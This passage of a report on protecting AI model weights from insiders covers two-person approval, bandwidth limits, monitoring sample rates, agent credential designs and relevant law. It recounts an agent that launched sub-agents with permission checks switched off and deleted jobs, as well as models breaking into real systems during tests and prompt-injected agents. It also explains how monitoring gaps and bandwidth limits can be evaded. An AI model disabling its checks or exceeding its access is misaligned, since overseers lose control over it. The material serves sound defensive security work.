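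| Delete the evidence | Copy log entries immediately to a system she can't administer |
| Use the emergency account | Divide its password between two people and raise an alarm at every use |

The most useful remedy is to keep the approvers' public keys in the service that releases the weights' decryption keys. Resetting an account in the identity service then doesn't change whose signature counts as an approval. The people who run the key-release service could still replace the approvers' keys, so they need their own two-person rule and shouldn't also administer the identity service.

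In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his administrator access to download gigabytes of company data. He shortened the retention period of some logs to one day, then joined the team investigating the theft while anonymously demanding about $2 million from the company. Investigators identified him because the virtual private network he used to hide his location briefly failed and exposed his home IP address. A US court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023. If Ubiquiti had kept a copy of the logs on a system he didn't control, the investigation would have depended much less on luck.

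Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's access, took a large number of classified files from the NSA in 2013. In response, the agency introduced a two-person rule for administrators and said it planned to cut their number by about 90 percent.

### How slow would the exit have to be?

A limit on outgoing data constrains an insider as much as a thief. The 2-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example contains 16 trillion bits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. For copying to take a year, the developer has to limit total outgoing traffic to about 507,000 bits a second.

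That rate is slow for copying weights but reasonable for sending text. At about four bytes per token, it allows roughly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 researchers to each receive replies at 50 tokens a second. It is far too low for a public product with millions of users, so public-facing copies of a model need a different limit or stronger protection of other kinds.

Under the SL5 draft, transfers too large for a weight enclave's physical limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data continuously. They speculate that sites could synchronise some kinds of training once a day by moving a device between buildings.

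An insider could first shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses some quality but cuts the transfer time from a year to three months. They could also get around the limit by using several connections, unless it applied to their combined traffic. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, which is one reason for having two people in the room.

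Small secrets pass through a bandwidth limit easily. At 3,000 bytes of text a page, 2,000 pages like Ding's come to 6 megabytes, which would take about a minute and a half to send at the limit. A 32-byte decryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second. Bandwidth limits therefore protect weights much better than research ideas or keys.

Anthropic reports that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. An insider who wants to send data out must use an approved destination or get a new one approved, and either action leaves a record.

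### Monitoring people who are allowed in

Monitoring is most practical when few people have access. A reviewer can read every request if ten custodians make 40 a week. But if 5,000 employees each open 50 internal documents a day, software has to examine 250,000 events, and even one false alarm per 10,000 events leaves investigators with 25 false alarms to check every day. Monitoring may also fail to distinguish someone who copies files slowly and carefully, as Ding did, from a diligent employee.

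Technical records can miss early signs of an insider threat. According to the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft, some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues, so an insider-threat team should include legal and human resources staff as well as security staff. Using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns, according to the same guidance. Staff who expect colleagues to treat complaints as warning signs may also stop reporting real security problems.

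In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. This "eyes on everything" state, as the company calls it, would make it less likely that an insider's uploads go undetected for a year. But the records would also form a single archive describing everything sensitive at the company, and its administrators would need the same restrictions as the identity system's administrators.

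### AI agents under staff credentials

Many requests inside a developer's network now come from AI agents that use an employee's login. Such an agent can do whatever the employee can, at any hour and much faster, and its actions are logged under the employee's name. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page or a code comment can make the agent act against the employee. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a form of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to such models.

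ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts an example that Anthropic disclosed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Staff discovered the incident because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. The monitoring system covered neither the employee nor the agents, so Anthropic could only infer that the agent had meant to delete its own jobs.

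Partial monitoring gives uneven protection. In the same account, one monitor examined 25 percent of important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If the monitor samples each action independently, it has a 94 percent chance of examining at least one of ten harmful actions at the 25 percent rate, but only an 18 percent chance of examining at least one of 100 at the 0.2 percent rate. Those rates date from before the end of August, when Anthropic said it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its most advanced models.

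Two 2026 papers propose giving AI agents their own credentials. In both designs, software outside the model decides what the agent may do, because a hijacked model could bypass any rule it was responsible for enforcing.

Dantuluri and Sundi confined their simulated sub-agents with an authorization broker, a program between agents and the tools they use. The broker ties each narrower, short-lived token to the receiving agent's workload identity. It also signs every restriction with a secret key, so an agent can't expand its own token's permissions.

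They based the tokens partly on macaroons, a 2014 design in which a holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. The arithmetic uses HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "read only")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "folder A only")

An agent that receives *t*₁ can compute *t*₂ and pass it on. The next agent can't compute *t*₁ from *t*₂, so it can't remove the limit to folder A. The service that knows *k* repeats the calculation and checks the result.

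The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token descended from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but this is weaker evidence because random forgeries should practically never pass. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is no reason to avoid such checks.

The tests used scripted agents instead of a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't connected the broker to the agent frameworks they examined. A narrow token also can't stop misuse within the task, since an agent with permission to edit one file can still put a backdoor in it.

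Existing practice is much looser. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. More than 40 percent exposed tools without any authentication.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, adapts passkeys to agents. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware, where the model can't read them. It works as follows:

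1. The authenticator creates a key pair for one agent and one service.
2. A person reads a plain-language mandate listing the permitted actions and their end date, then signs it with an ordinary passkey.
3. When the agent wants to act, the program that launched it supplies the service's address from the live connection. A hijacked model therefore can't have the authenticator sign for a false address.
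4. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate before signing. For risky actions, it first sends the details to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

An agent may delegate part of its work only under a narrower mandate. When a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key under a new mandate, so no one has to copy the old key.

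Ganesan hasn't built or measured the full system. He judged how it would have affected five real incidents and concluded that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of them, the 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by telling AI tools on those machines to search for secrets. With keys in hardware, there would have been no key files to collect. His judgement is convincing about preventing intruders from copying keys. But most desktop operating systems can't prove which program is asking for a signature, so an intruder with administrator rights could still get the authenticator to sign the intruder's requests.

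Ganesan also excludes a person who knowingly approves harmful actions, who is the insider with valid credentials acting through an agent. A developer could require two people to sign the mandate for any agent that can access model weights, with the same arithmetic and weaknesses as any other dual authorization.

Some guidance already recommends keeping keys away from the model. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to keep API keys out of the test environment, after models in such tests broke into real systems.

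### How well protected are OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL3) of RAND's five security levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

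News coverage described RAND's security level 3 (SL3) as enough to stop criminals but not states. SL3 is also meant to stop a single insider with access, so a developer below that level may not reliably stop one of its own employees.

Anthropic objected that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders can't see most of the controls that matter, such as who can approve access to weights. But it doesn't answer the main point, because Anthropic's own August risk report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its protections. The company added that no leading AI developer could stop them.

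How much an exclusion for sophisticated insiders leaves out depends on who counts as one. A 2025 revision of Anthropic's safety policy used the term for employees who already had access to systems that process weights, or could request it. Far more employees fit that definition than are likely to be trained spies.

ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the August report, including outgoing bandwidth limits, two-person approval for access to weights, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The methods in this section are therefore in use at one leading developer, but outsiders can't tell where they have exceptions.

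The same report disclosed a smaller failure involving contractors. In April 2026, a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. This may be the same incident as the forum group's use of Mythos, since the month and model match, but the accounts describe the credential differently.

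Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry than it meets itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that standard is that theft of weights shouldn't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. The company also expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes other routes to its models' abilities, such as false accounts and distillation.

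Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security work, and AsiaOne reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of improvements by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

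### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Developers that sign it must set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers. An earlier draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final version doesn't name a level.

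The code's security appendix is more specific about weights the developer hasn't released. It calls for a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and access only for explicitly authorised people and software, with an audit at least every six months. For insiders, it adds background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain the weights. It also calls for isolating models so they can't copy themselves out. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, and the code doesn't specifically require two people to approve access.

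California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer with weak but accurately described controls can comply. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which gives a worried colleague of a corrupt insider a way to report concerns.

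Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of its systems. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a checkpoint and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the code would have to tell the EU's AI Office, but that provision of SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell California.
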